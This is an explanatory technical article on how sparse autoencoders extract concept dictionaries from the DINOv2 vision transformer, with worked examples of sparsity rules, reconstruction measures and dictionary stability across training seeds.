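# Sparse concept dictionaries for self-supervised vision transformers: how concepts are extracted and ranked by task importance

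## Self-supervised vision transformers, their task heads and the idea of a concept

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and computes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each square. A self-supervised vision transformer learns to do this from unlabelled images alone. DINOv2, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, is a widely used example. Engineers feed its vectors to small add-on models that name objects, outline them or estimate how far away they are. It is much less clear what the vectors contain, and a concept dictionary is one way to find out. The dictionary is a list of directions, often thousands of them, chosen so that each vector is roughly a sum of a few entries. An importance score then measures how much each entry contributes to a particular task. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary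 of 32,000 concepts for one version of DINOv2 and scored the concepts' importance for three tasks.

### From an image to 261 vectors

The version in question is DINOv2-B with four registers, the second smallest of four sizes. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, arranged in 16 rows of 16. Each square holds 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), and a linear map turns these into a patch token of 768 numbers. The model then adds five tokens that belong to no square: one cls token (short for "class"), which serves as a summary of the whole image, and four register tokens. Microsoft's *facebook dinov2 base imagenet1k 1 layer*, a model card, gives the same count for this image size. The 261 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers, hold about 200,000 numbers, more than the roughly 150,000 colour values in the image.

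The tokens then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token weighted averages of vectors computed from all the tokens, and a small network transforms each token separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. After twelve layers, the activation of a patch in the top left corner can hold information about an animal in the bottom right, so a patch token's position does not reliably show which part of the image its activation describes.

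Registers are blank tokens that were added to the design later to fix a problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that about 2% of patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had vectors far longer than the others, and that these outliers were in areas of uniform background. A linear model could recover the position of an ordinary patch from its activation 41.7% of the time, but that of an outlier only 22.8% of the time. However, a classifier given a single outlier token identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch token. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they added registers for that purpose, the outliers disappeared. They found outliers only in models of size "Large" and above, so on that evidence the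 base model did not have this problem.

It is less clear what the registers hold. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that in the "Large" DINOv2, one constructed token reproduced most of the effect of four registers on the other tokens (a cosine similarity of 0.834, where 1 means the same direction). The paper suggests that the registers' main role may be to hold large activations. Fel and colleagues, however, found hundreds of concepts that occur only on registers, including ones for lighting and motion blur. The two findings can both be right, because the first concerns the registers' effect on other tokens rather than their contents, and the studies used models of different sizes.

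### Training without labels

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained the model with two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Both receive crops of the same image, but different ones. For each crop a small extra network converts the cls token into scores for a long list of "prototypes", categories that have no names and that form during training. A softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The student's task is to match the teacher's proportions, and the loss is

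L = −Σ pₜ log pₛ

where pₜ stands for the teacher's proportions and pₛ for the student's. With three prototypes, suppose that the teacher gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The loss is then 0.887. It would fall to 0.802 if the student matched the teacher exactly, and no other answer would bring it lower. The teacher has no outside knowledge. Its weights are a running average of the student's own past weights, and a balancing step discourages the pair from settling on the same answer for every image.

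For a second loss, the procedure hides some of the student's patches, and the student has to predict the teacher's output for them from the rest of the image. The two losses support different abilities. In a test run without the patch loss, the score on the segmentation benchmark ADE20K fell from 47.1 to 44.2, while accuracy on ImageNet, the standard classification benchmark, fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%. Oquab and colleagues trained the base model to reproduce the outputs of their largest model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and dropped the masking at that stage.

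In a classifier trained on labels, at least one layer has named units, because each output stands for a class. DINOv2's losses do not refer to classes, object boundaries or distances, and its prototype scores are not used after training. Fel and colleagues therefore begin their summary of the work by asking what the model encodes, which features are available to later tasks, and how training without labels can produce features that a simple model can use.

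Part of the answer lies in the data. The 142 million training images had no labels, but their selection was related to the tasks. Oquab and colleagues started from existing benchmark datasets and searched a large pool of web images for similar pictures. Close to four fifths of the final collection are ImageNet images or their near neighbours, and a million each came from searches based on ADE20K and on the indoor depth benchmark NYU Depth V2. The selection does not explain everything, though, because a model trained on the same number of unselected web images scored 2.5 points lower on ImageNet but slightly higher on ADE20K, at 48.5 against 47.7.

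Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) introduced DINOv2's successor in *DINOv3*. They trained a model of 7 billion parameters and distilled it into smaller ones; *UltraBench 2* (2026) gives the size of its training set as 1.689 billion images. They had found that patch features in large models deteriorate over long training, so they used Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image close to those from an earlier checkpoint. Patch features can improve in one respect without clearly improving in another. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a variant of Gram anchoring that used an older DINO model as its reference helped a base-size model match points across views, but had mixed effects on how well its features preserved appearance. In a larger model, it helped the deep layers preserve appearance but did not consistently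 improve matching. A dictionary made for DINOv2 describes DINOv2's activations, so researchers would have to build and test another for DINOv3.

### Frozen backbones and linear heads

To use such a model for a task, one usually leaves all its weights as they are, which makes it a frozen backbone, and trains only a small model on the activations. That small model is the task head. In the simplest case it is linear:

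Y = AWᵀ

A holds one activation per row, W holds one row of weights per output, and Y holds the scores. The formula leaves out the constant that heads usually add to each output. If activations had three numbers instead of 768, a token with activation (2, 0, 1) and an output with weights (0.5, −1, 1) would give a score of 2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 2. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation extends along it.

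The meaning of a row depends on the task. In classification, a row stands for a class, such as "rabbit". The head that Fel and colleagues describe takes the cls token joined to the average of the patch tokens, so a row has 1,536 weights, half for each part. Since the score of an average equals the average of the scores, every patch counts equally toward the patch half of the score, whether it shows the rabbit or the grass.

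In segmentation, each row stands for a category of surface or object. The head scores each patch separately, producing a coarse map that software then enlarges to the size of the image. For depth estimation, Oquab and colleagues divided the range of possible distances into 256 equal intervals and gave each its own row. With a range of ten metres, each row would cover about four centimetres. The head takes as input each patch token joined to the cls token. It then normalises the 256 scores and uses them to weight the distances, so the scores are linear in the activations but the final depth estimate is not.

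These plain heads perform well. On DINOv2-B without registers, Oquab and colleagues report 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a mean overlap of 47.3% between predicted and true regions on ADE20K, and a typical depth error of about 0.4 metres on NYU Depth V2. Retraining the backbone together with the head raised their largest model's ImageNet accuracy only from 86.5% to 88.5%. Most of the information needed for classification is therefore already in the activations, and weighted sums can extract it.

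### Why single neurons are poor units of meaning

One could look for that content in each of the 768 numbers separately. Each number is the output of one unit, or neuron, and one could collect the images that activate it most and see what they have in common. However, neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single one responds to several unrelated patterns. Fel and colleagues add two further objections to treating each neuron as a feature. First, it limits the number of features to 768, which seems few for a model that separates a thousand classes and also estimates depth. Second, the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. If one rotates all activations by a rotation R and the rows of W along with them, every neuron's value changes but the scores do not, because (AR)(WR)ᵀ = AWᵀ. A linear head therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of axes to another, although the axes matter somewhat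 inside the network, where some operations act on each coordinate separately.

Polysemantic neurons are to be expected if a network stores more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. Suppose two neurons store three features, which point along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value rises with the first feature and falls with either of the others, so that value alone does not identify any of them. Projecting the activation onto the three feature directions does identify a feature that is present by itself. If only the first feature is present, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the positive value correctly picks it out. If the first two features are both present at full strength, they partly cancel and each registers at only half its strength. If all three are present at full strength, the activation is zero and none can be recovered,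 so superposition works only when few features are active at once.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis generalises this picture. In the form that Fel and colleagues give it, an activation a with d numbers satisfies the hypothesis if one can write it as

a = zD

where D is a dictionary of c directions, each of length one, and z holds one weight for each direction. Three conditions apply:

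- Overcompleteness: there are many more directions than dimensions (c ≫ d).
- Near-orthogonality: no two directions overlap by more than a small amount ε, so that |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair.
- Sparsity: at most k of the weights in z differ from zero, and k is far smaller than c.

Fel and colleagues chose c = 32,000 and k = 8 for their dictionary, with d = 768. The dictionary therefore has about 42 directions per dimension, and each token uses at most 8 of the 32,000 directions, or one in 4,000.

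A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions that are all exactly at right angles to one another. It can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular, because their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Two directions drawn at random in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.04, which puts them about two degrees off a right angle. Among the roughly 512 million pairs formed by 32,000 random directions, the largest cosine would be little more than 0.2. Interference was much stronger in the two-neuron example, where the cosines were −0.5, because that space had only two dimensions.

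The definition lets researchers search for features by computing D and z from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for the purpose, does this at scale. The definition fixes no values for ε or k, so a researcher can often rescue the hypothesis by loosening one of them. It also does not require that only one dictionary fit the activations, or that the dictionary's directions mean anything. Fel and colleagues used the hypothesis as a working assumption but came to doubt parts of it, and proposed regions in place of single directions.

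### Three questions in one word

In this literature, a concept is a dictionary entry together with the weights that indicate where and how strongly it occurs. In everyday use the word implies more than that, and discussions of concepts easily confuse three separate questions.

A model encodes whatever someone could recover from its activations. In the position test of Darcet and colleagues, for example, a linear model trained to find a patch's place in the image often succeeds. This is evidence that the activations encode position, but it does not show that a classifier uses it. A dictionary also describes what the model encodes, because it is fitted to the activations without reference to a task.

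Heads on the same backbone can differ in what they use from its activations. In the three-number example, adding any multiple of (1, 0.5, 0) to the activation leaves the score at 2, because that direction is at right angles to the weights (0.5, −1, 1). Whatever the direction encodes has no effect on this head's score. Standard heads also discard the registers at the output, so a concept that occurs only on registers makes no direct contribution to the score, although registers may have influenced the other tokens in earlier layers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes linear classifiers trained on the registers together with the averaged patches, and in one version the cls token as well, which makes the registers' contents available to the head.

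Neither a good reconstruction nor a high importance score shows that a person would recognise the concept. When Fel and colleagues call each of their 32,000 concepts "interpretable as a linear probe", they mean that one can treat its direction like a row of W and compute a score from it, which is true of any direction. Among the concepts that matter most for the class "rabbit", they found one that is active almost everywhere in the picture except on the rabbit. Someone who saw only a map of where it is active would probably call it background, but its activation disappears when the rabbit is removed.

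## How a sparse autoencoder builds the dictionary

To extract concepts from a vision transformer, researchers collect its activations on many images and search for a dictionary D and codes Z whose product comes close to them. If the activations are stacked as a matrix A, with one token per row, the problem is to

minimise ‖A − ZD‖²

where the expression stands for the sum of the squared differences over all entries. On its own, this problem has a useless solution. If D lists the 768 coordinate axes and Z is a copy of A, the error is zero and the "concepts" are the single neurons again. Constraints on Z and D exclude such solutions, and the choice of constraints determines what kind of concept comes out. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, wrote several older extraction methods and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as versions of this one problem, and Fel and colleagues used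 the same scheme for the 32,000 concepts of DINOv2.

### One problem, several sets of constraints

ACE, ICE and CRAFT are earlier methods for extracting concepts from image classifiers. In this scheme, each corresponds to a classical data analysis technique.

| Method | Constraint | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | Each row of Z has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | One atom per token, at full strength | Mixtures and degrees |
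| Principal component analysis, PCA (ICE) | DDᵀ = I | Sums of perpendicular atoms, with positive or negative weights | More atoms than dimensions |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation, NMF (CRAFT) | Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0 | Sums of parts | Cancellation between atoms, and negative activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Z is the output of an encoder, with at most k non-zero codes per token | Sums of a few atoms from a long list | Codes that the encoder cannot compute |

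k-means sorts the tokens into groups and replaces each token with the average of its group. This makes combinations expensive. If patches could show any of ten objects in any of ten colours and ten textures, k-means would need 1,000 atoms to tell all the combinations apart. A method that adds atoms together could manage with 30.

PCA represents each token as a sum of atoms, but the atoms must all be at right angles to each other, so DINOv2-B could have at most 768 of them. For the same reason, PCA could not find the three features that two neurons store in superposition. Its codes are also dense, meaning nearly every atom contributes to every token.

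NMF only adds atoms together, so one atom cannot cancel part of another, and one can read the result as a list of parts. However, NMF requires activations with no negative values, and DINOv2's activations have them. Two common variants accept negative activations. Semi-NMF lets the atoms have negative entries but keeps the codes non-negative, and Convex-NMF builds each atom as a weighted average of activations.

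An SAE can have many more atoms than dimensions, and the atoms can point in any direction, but each token can use only a limited number of them. A small network, the encoder, computes the codes, instead of a separate optimization problem being solved for each token. Researchers can therefore train an SAE in batches with standard deep learning tools, which is the main reason they use it on hundreds of millions of tokens.

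### One token, step by step

Suppose that activations have three numbers and that the dictionary has four atoms, each of length one:

D₁ = (1, 0, 0)
D₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)
D₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6)
D₄ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)

The token to encode is a = (3, 1.6, 1.3).

1. The encoder computes a score for each atom, as a weighted sum of the token's numbers plus a constant. To keep the arithmetic short, let the weights equal the atoms and let the constants be zero. The score for D₂ is then 0 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 2. The four scores are 3, 2, 0.5 and −0.52.
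2. A sparsity rule turns most scores into zeros. If the rule is to keep the two largest, the codes are z = (3, 2, 0, 0).
3. The decoder multiplies the codes by the dictionary: 3D₁ + 2D₂ = (3, 1.2, 1.6).
4. The loss compares this with the token. The differences are 0, 0.4 and −0.3, and their squares add up to 0.25, about 2% of the token's squared length of 13.25.

The training algorithm computes how the loss would change with each encoder weight and each number in the dictionary, adjusts them all slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this with the next batch of tokens. No term in the loss refers to objects, classes or human words.

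The example also shows a weakness of this simple encoder. The token (−1.2, 1.6, 0) is exactly twice D₄, so a single code could reconstruct it perfectly. But its scores are −1.2, 0.96, 1.28 and 2, because D₂ and D₃ overlap with D₄. Keeping the two largest scores adds an unnecessary 1.28 times D₃ to the reconstruction, which gives a squared error of 1.64, or 41% of the token's squared length. Real SAEs reduce this problem by learning encoder weights that differ from the atoms. Still, one linear map followed by a cut-off cannot always find the best combination. Methods that solve for each token's codes separately can find better ones, but they need much more computation.

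### Five rules for sparsity

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, review the common rules for making codes sparse. Early SAEs apply ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and add an L1 penalty (the sum of the codes multiplied by a constant λ) to the loss. The penalty removes small codes but also shrinks large ones. Gated SAEs avoid this shrinkage by computing separately whether an atom is active and how strongly. JumpReLU uses a separate threshold for each concept, setting scores below it to zero and leaving the others unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest scores for each token. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can have more than k codes and others fewer.

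The results for the example scores 3, 2, 0.5 and −0.52 are below. For BatchTopK, the batch also has a second token, with scores 1.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.63.

| Rule | Codes of the first token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | 3, 2, 0.5, 0 | 0 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty, λ = 1 (best possible codes) | 2.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
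| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3, 2, 0.5, 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty selects the same two atoms as TopK but has three times the error, and all of that error comes from shrinkage. BatchTopK assigns three of its four codes to the first token and one to the second. Its total error over both tokens is 0.13, compared with 0.29 for TopK with the same number of codes.

TopK and BatchTopK need no penalty, so there is no λ to tune, but they require choosing k. Wang and colleagues call this choice an open problem and propose sparsemax, a rule that uses each token's scores to set its number of codes. In their tests on the language model GPT-2, sparsemax gave lower reconstruction errors than the other rules. But their SAE also has a different encoder and decoder, so the tests do not show how much of the gain comes from sparsemax.

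Strict cut-offs can produce dead atoms. If an atom's score never passes the cut-off, the atom has no influence on the reconstruction, so the loss provides no signal for improving it, and it may stay unused for the rest of training. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss, which *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes for its own SAEs. The procedure marks atoms that have not fired (had a non-zero code) for a given number of steps, temporarily reactivates those with the highest scores, and trains them to reconstruct the error left by the active atoms. In the worked example, the TopK error of (0, 0.4, −0.3) is exactly half of D₃, so D₃ would have been the right atom to revive if it had been dead.

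### How well SAEs reconstruct

Two measures describe the trade-off. Sparsity is the number of non-zero codes per token, often written L0. For reconstruction the usual measure is

R² = 1 − ‖A − ZD‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

where Ā repeats the average activation in every row. An R² of 0 means that the dictionary does no better than guessing the average every time, and an R² of 100% means a perfect copy.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues compared three types of SAE (ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU) with Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF. They used activations from four vision models: DINOv2; SigLIP, which learns from images with captions; a standard vision transformer (ViT); and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. They trained the SAEs for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on up to 250 million tokens per epoch. At the same level of sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the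 two NMF methods.

The DINOv2 results come from dictionaries of 2,000 concepts in which 90% of the codes were zero. Among the SAEs, JumpReLU reached an R² of 89.9%, TopK 89.5%, and ReLU with L1 83.9%. Semi-NMF reached 67.4% and Convex-NMF 55.5%. About 6% of the atoms were dead with Semi-NMF and 3% with Convex-NMF, but practically none were dead with the three SAEs.

The gap may make the classical methods look weaker than they are. Fel and colleagues trained both NMF variants by gradient descent, which is not the usual way to solve them, and controlled their sparsity with an L1 penalty. The three methods that used this penalty have the three lowest scores, so shrinkage may explain part of the gap. A good dictionary also has to be consistent across training runs, and in the same comparison the dictionaries from ordinary SAEs were much less consistent than those from the NMF variants.

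### The recipe for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained their main dictionary on all 261 tokens per image from DINOv2-B with four registers, using about 1.4 million ImageNet images with augmentation (altered copies such as crops). They used 32,000 atoms and set k to 8. A single-layer encoder with BatchTopK produced the codes. They required each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, which was meant to make separate training runs produce similar dictionaries. They trained for 50 epochs with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and report an R² above 88%.

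The paper's formula limits each token to eight codes, but BatchTopK fixes only the average number of codes per token across a batch. A complicated patch can therefore have more than eight if simpler patches have fewer.

Each of the 1.4 million images has 261 tokens, so one pass through the data covers about 365 million tokens, and 50 passes cover about 18 billion. With eight codes per token, each pass produces about 2.9 billion firings, an average of about 91,000 for each of the 32,000 atoms.

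Few atoms are likely to fire close to the average of 91,000 times. The dataset has about 1,400 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a concept that occurred in only one class would have to cover 65 of the 256 patches in every image of that class to reach the average. A concept for a rabbit's ear will fire far less often. Fel and colleagues found three atoms that fire across the whole dataset and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. They also found that rarely active concepts tend to have larger codes when they fire.

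The autoencoder can describe a typical token with eight atom indices and eight weights, or 16 numbers instead of 768. This description loses up to 12% of the variance. Because variance is based on squared distances, a 12% loss means that the reconstruction misses by about 35% of the typical distance between an activation and the average. The missing part can still affect a task head's score, but a ranking of concepts does not include it.

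A squared-error loss gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Fel and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many of the atoms crowd into a small part of the space. The loss doesn't account for how much weight the heads give each direction, so the dictionary may poorly reconstruct a low-variance direction that strongly affects a head's output.

### Choices that shape the result

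Researchers training an SAE must choose a layer, the types of token, the number of atoms, k and the training images. The table shows how much these choices vary in recent work. It gives dictionary size as the number of atoms per dimension of the activations. Two entries, from Ro and colleagues and from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), concern CLIP, a model that learns by matching images to their captions. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes separate SAEs for patch tokens and cls tokens in a large version of DINOv3.

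| Source | Model and tokens | Layer | Atoms per dimension | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2-B, all tokens | The activations that the heads use | 42 | 8 |
| *From Activation to Intervention* | DINOv3-L, patch tokens | Last but one | 16 | 32 |
| *From Activation to Intervention* | DINOv3-L, cls token | Last | 4 | 32 |
| Ro and colleagues | CLIP (three versions), four random patch tokens per image | Last | 32 | 30 |
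| *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* | CLIP-L, cls token | Several, from the 11th on | 1 to 64 | 20 |

A dictionary used to rank concepts for a task head has to describe the same layer activations that the head receives, because the ranking multiplies the dictionary's atoms by the head's weights. For other purposes, earlier layers can be just as interesting. Fel and colleagues found that information about a token's position occupies more dimensions in DINOv2's earlier layers and shrinks to about two by the second-to-last layer. A dictionary for an earlier layer would therefore probably need more atoms for position.

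**Dictionary size.** More atoms allow finer distinctions. With 16,000 atoms for DINOv2, the *Archetypal SAE* study found separate concepts for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, and one for barbers that did not fire on their customers. Ro and colleagues point out that finer concepts are also harder to label reliably. A larger dictionary does not always reduce the error, either. In the GPT-2 tests of Wang and colleagues, the normalised error of a TopK SAE was 0.014 with 3,072 atoms, 0.059 with 6,144, 0.010 with 12,288 and 0.055 with 24,576. This erratic pattern suggests that other details of training mattered at least as much as size.

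**Number of active codes.** Eight is a low value for k, even compared with the others in the table. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), where the number of active codes could vary, patch tokens had between 300 and 700, with more in the centre of the image. GPT-2's tokens had 20 to 50. This might mean that image patches need many more concepts than words do, but a rule that permits many small codes will also tend to produce them. The 2,000-concept dictionaries for DINOv2 suggest that patches can be represented with fewer concepts if the dictionary is larger. If 90% of their codes were zero, each token used about 200 atoms, but their R² was almost the same as that of the 32,000-concept dictionary, which used eight. The drawback of using so few may be that atoms become more specific, since a single atom for brown fur uses one of the eight active codes, while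 separate atoms for "brown" and "fur" use two.

A dictionary can only contain patterns that occur in its training images, and patterns that always occur together are learned as one. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) estimates that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show them on a beach and 15% under water. Training an SAE on these images does little to make it separate turtle from sand in the activations of surrounding patches. The DINOv3 SAEs were trained separately on ImageNet and on specialised collections of birds and cars, which gives each collection its own vocabulary but makes it harder to compare concepts between them.

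### Patch tokens and the cls token

An SAE trained on patch tokens gives a code for each square of the image, and these codes can be drawn as a map. Averaging them gives a score for the whole image, as Choi and Lim do with an SAE for CLIP. The average doesn't show how much of the image a concept covers, because a concept with a code of 8 on four of 256 patches gets the same score, 0.125, as one with a code of 0.125 on every patch. An SAE trained on the cls token scores the whole image directly but cannot produce a map, because each image has only one cls token.

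The amount of data differs too, because each image supplies hundreds of patch tokens but only one cls token. For ImageNet, the patch SAE in *From Activation to Intervention* processed 100 million tokens in training, while the cls SAE processed 2 million and had a quarter as many atoms. The patch tokens were also shuffled before training because neighbouring patches resemble one another.

Fel and colleagues instead trained one dictionary on all types of token. Patches make up 98% of these tokens, registers 1.5% and cls tokens 0.4%. The loss counts every token equally, so errors on the cls token add little to it. They found that in an archetypal SAE for the same model, the error was about even across tokens except on the cls token, where it was highest. This is a disadvantage for studying classification, because half of the classification head's weights apply to the cls token.

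The 32,000-concept dictionary shows a similar imbalance. Alongside the hundreds of register-only concepts, Fel and colleagues found just one that fires only on the cls token. That concept is active in every image and seems to identify the token's type, so it carries no information about the picture. The dictionary must therefore describe the cls token's content using only atoms that also fire on patches or registers. This could mean that the cls token mostly repeats information that other tokens hold. It could equally result from the training mixture, because atoms used by only one token in 261 would do little to reduce the loss. Training a second dictionary on cls tokens alone and comparing the atoms would help decide between these explanations.

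However, separate dictionaries do not always fit better. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) compares SAEs trained on different tokens of DINOv2. The SAE trained on all tokens of a small model with registers explained the most variance, 80.9%. SAEs trained only on registers, or only on the patch tokens with unusually high norms that appear in models without registers, produced reconstructions with a lower cosine similarity to the originals, about 0.63. These tokens are rare, so the SAEs may have had too few examples or too little variety to learn from.

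### Whether codes stay with the right patch

A map of codes is easy to misread, because attention can bring a concept into a patch's activation from elsewhere in the image.

Ro and colleagues measured this for CLIP by cutting two overlapping crops from an image, shifted by the width of one patch. The shared patches contain identical pixels and differ only in position and surroundings. If a concept depends on what is in the patch, its map should look the same in both crops. They calculated how far the activity in one map would have to move to match the other, and averaged this distance over the five images in which the concept was strongest. Most concepts had low values and stayed in place, but a distinct group had high values. Those concepts seem to describe the image as a whole, and their location on the map has little meaning.

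The most direct figures comparing DINOv2 and CLIP come from Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used an existing SAE for a language model rather than training SAEs on the vision models. They trained a linear map that converts visual tokens into inputs for that language model, and required the converted tokens to be easy to reconstruct with the SAE. The SAE's concepts already have text labels, so an image patch can activate a concept labeled "cat".

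Kravets and colleagues took the three strongest concepts at each layer on 380 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around objects. They used a language model to discard concepts whose labels did not match an object in the picture. The score is the share of the remaining concepts whose most active token was inside the object's box. They also tested I-JEPA, a self-supervised model that learns to predict the representations of hidden image regions.

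| Vision model | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

DINOv2 is ahead with all three language models, and its score hardly changes between them. CLIP's score triples when the larger Gemma model replaces the smaller one, so the test does not measure the vision model alone. Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference between DINOv2 and CLIP to training, since CLIP learns to match whole images to captions while DINOv2 also learns from individual patches. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data, and the study did not vary the training method separately.

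The result supports using DINOv2 for patch-level dictionaries, with two reservations. First, the test used codes from a language model's dictionary, and a dictionary learned from DINOv2's own activations could behave differently. Second, the test covers only strong concepts whose labels name a visible object, and only the most active token for each. The concept that Fel and colleagues found everywhere in the picture except on the rabbit would have failed the test. DINOv2 can therefore score above 0.9 and still have important concepts that fire away from the object they depend on.

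## Whether the same dictionary comes out twice

An SAE starts training with random weights and receives its training tokens in random order. If this randomness determines which concepts it learns, the most important concepts for "rabbit" in one run may be missing from the next. To check, researchers train the SAE again with a different seed, the number that sets all the random choices, and compare the two dictionaries.

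### Measuring agreement between two runs

The atoms of a dictionary have no natural order, so atom 17 in one run may correspond to atom 1,203 in another. A comparison therefore starts by pairing them. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues define the stability of two dictionaries D and D′ as

Stability(D, D′) = max over π of (1/c) Σᵢ Dᵢ · D′π(i)

where c is the number of atoms, every atom has length one, and π gives each atom Dᵢ exactly one partner, D′π(i). Each product is then the cosine of the angle between two partners, and the score is the average cosine under the best possible pairing. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds that pairing without trying all of them.

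Suppose that the first run produces D₁ = (1, 0) and D₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the second produces D′₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and D′₂ = (0, 1). The cosines are:

| | D′₁ | D′₂ |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 0.8 | 0 |
| D₂ | 0.96 | 0.8 |

D₂ is closest to D′₁, but pairing them leaves D₁ with D′₂, and the average is only 0.48. The other pairing averages 0.8, so the stability is 0.8. Some studies drop the one-to-one rule and compare each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. That gives 0.88 here, because D′₁ is the nearest neighbour of both D₁ and D₂.

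### What a score of 0.5 means

Fel and colleagues trained each extraction method four times on the same activations, changing only the seed. TopK SAEs for DINOv2 reached a stability of about 0.5. The results were similar when they altered 5% or 10% of the data. As a first approximation, they read a score of 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear in a new run and the other half are new and at right angles to the old ones.

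Other patterns could also produce an average of 0.5. If every atom had turned by 60 degrees, the score would be 0.5 and no concept would have survived intact. Unrelated atoms also score above zero, because each is paired with its best available match. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, but the largest of 32,000 such values is roughly 0.15. If surviving atoms scored 1 and all others 0.15, a mean of 0.5 would put the surviving share at 41%. An example in the paper also doesn't fit a simple split between surviving and unrelated atoms. The second most important "rabbit" concept in one TopK run had a counterpart in another run with a cosine of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees, which is between a match and a right angle.

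The distribution of the cosines is more informative than their average. Paulo and Belrose (2025) examined this distribution for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner whether they compared atoms or encoder weights, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both comparisons. By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 atoms for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The cosines formed a high group and a low group, roughly as the "half survive" reading assumes. Even with nine runs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the others.

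A feature that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature fired. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to word fragments, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

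*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports similar counts for DINOv2, using SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty. At layer 11 with 6,144 atoms, both cosines exceeded 0.7 in 51% of pairs. The share rose to 79% at the same layer with half as many atoms, and fell to 20% at layer 6. "Half the concepts" therefore describes one setting, not DINOv2 in general. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries, which suggests that an ordinary SAE with 32,000 atoms would be less stable than one with 2,000.

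Two dictionaries can also have low agreement between individual atoms and still span the same subspace. Suppose one run finds the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The stability is only 0.71, although both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs and counted how often each feature of one run had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in the others. Many features recurred in nearly every run. A smaller group recurred in almost none, but each run's unstable features together spanned much the same subspace.

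Gerasimov and colleagues deleted unstable features from a GPT-2 dictionary in one test and stable features in another. They deleted four times as many unstable features because these fire less often, but deleting the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction far more. If DINOv2 behaves the same way, a new run would mostly change the less influential part of the dictionary, but the GPT-2 results don't establish that it does.

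### Building atoms from real activations

Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE as a remedy. Its constraint, which the 32,000-concept dictionary also obeys, makes each atom a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA

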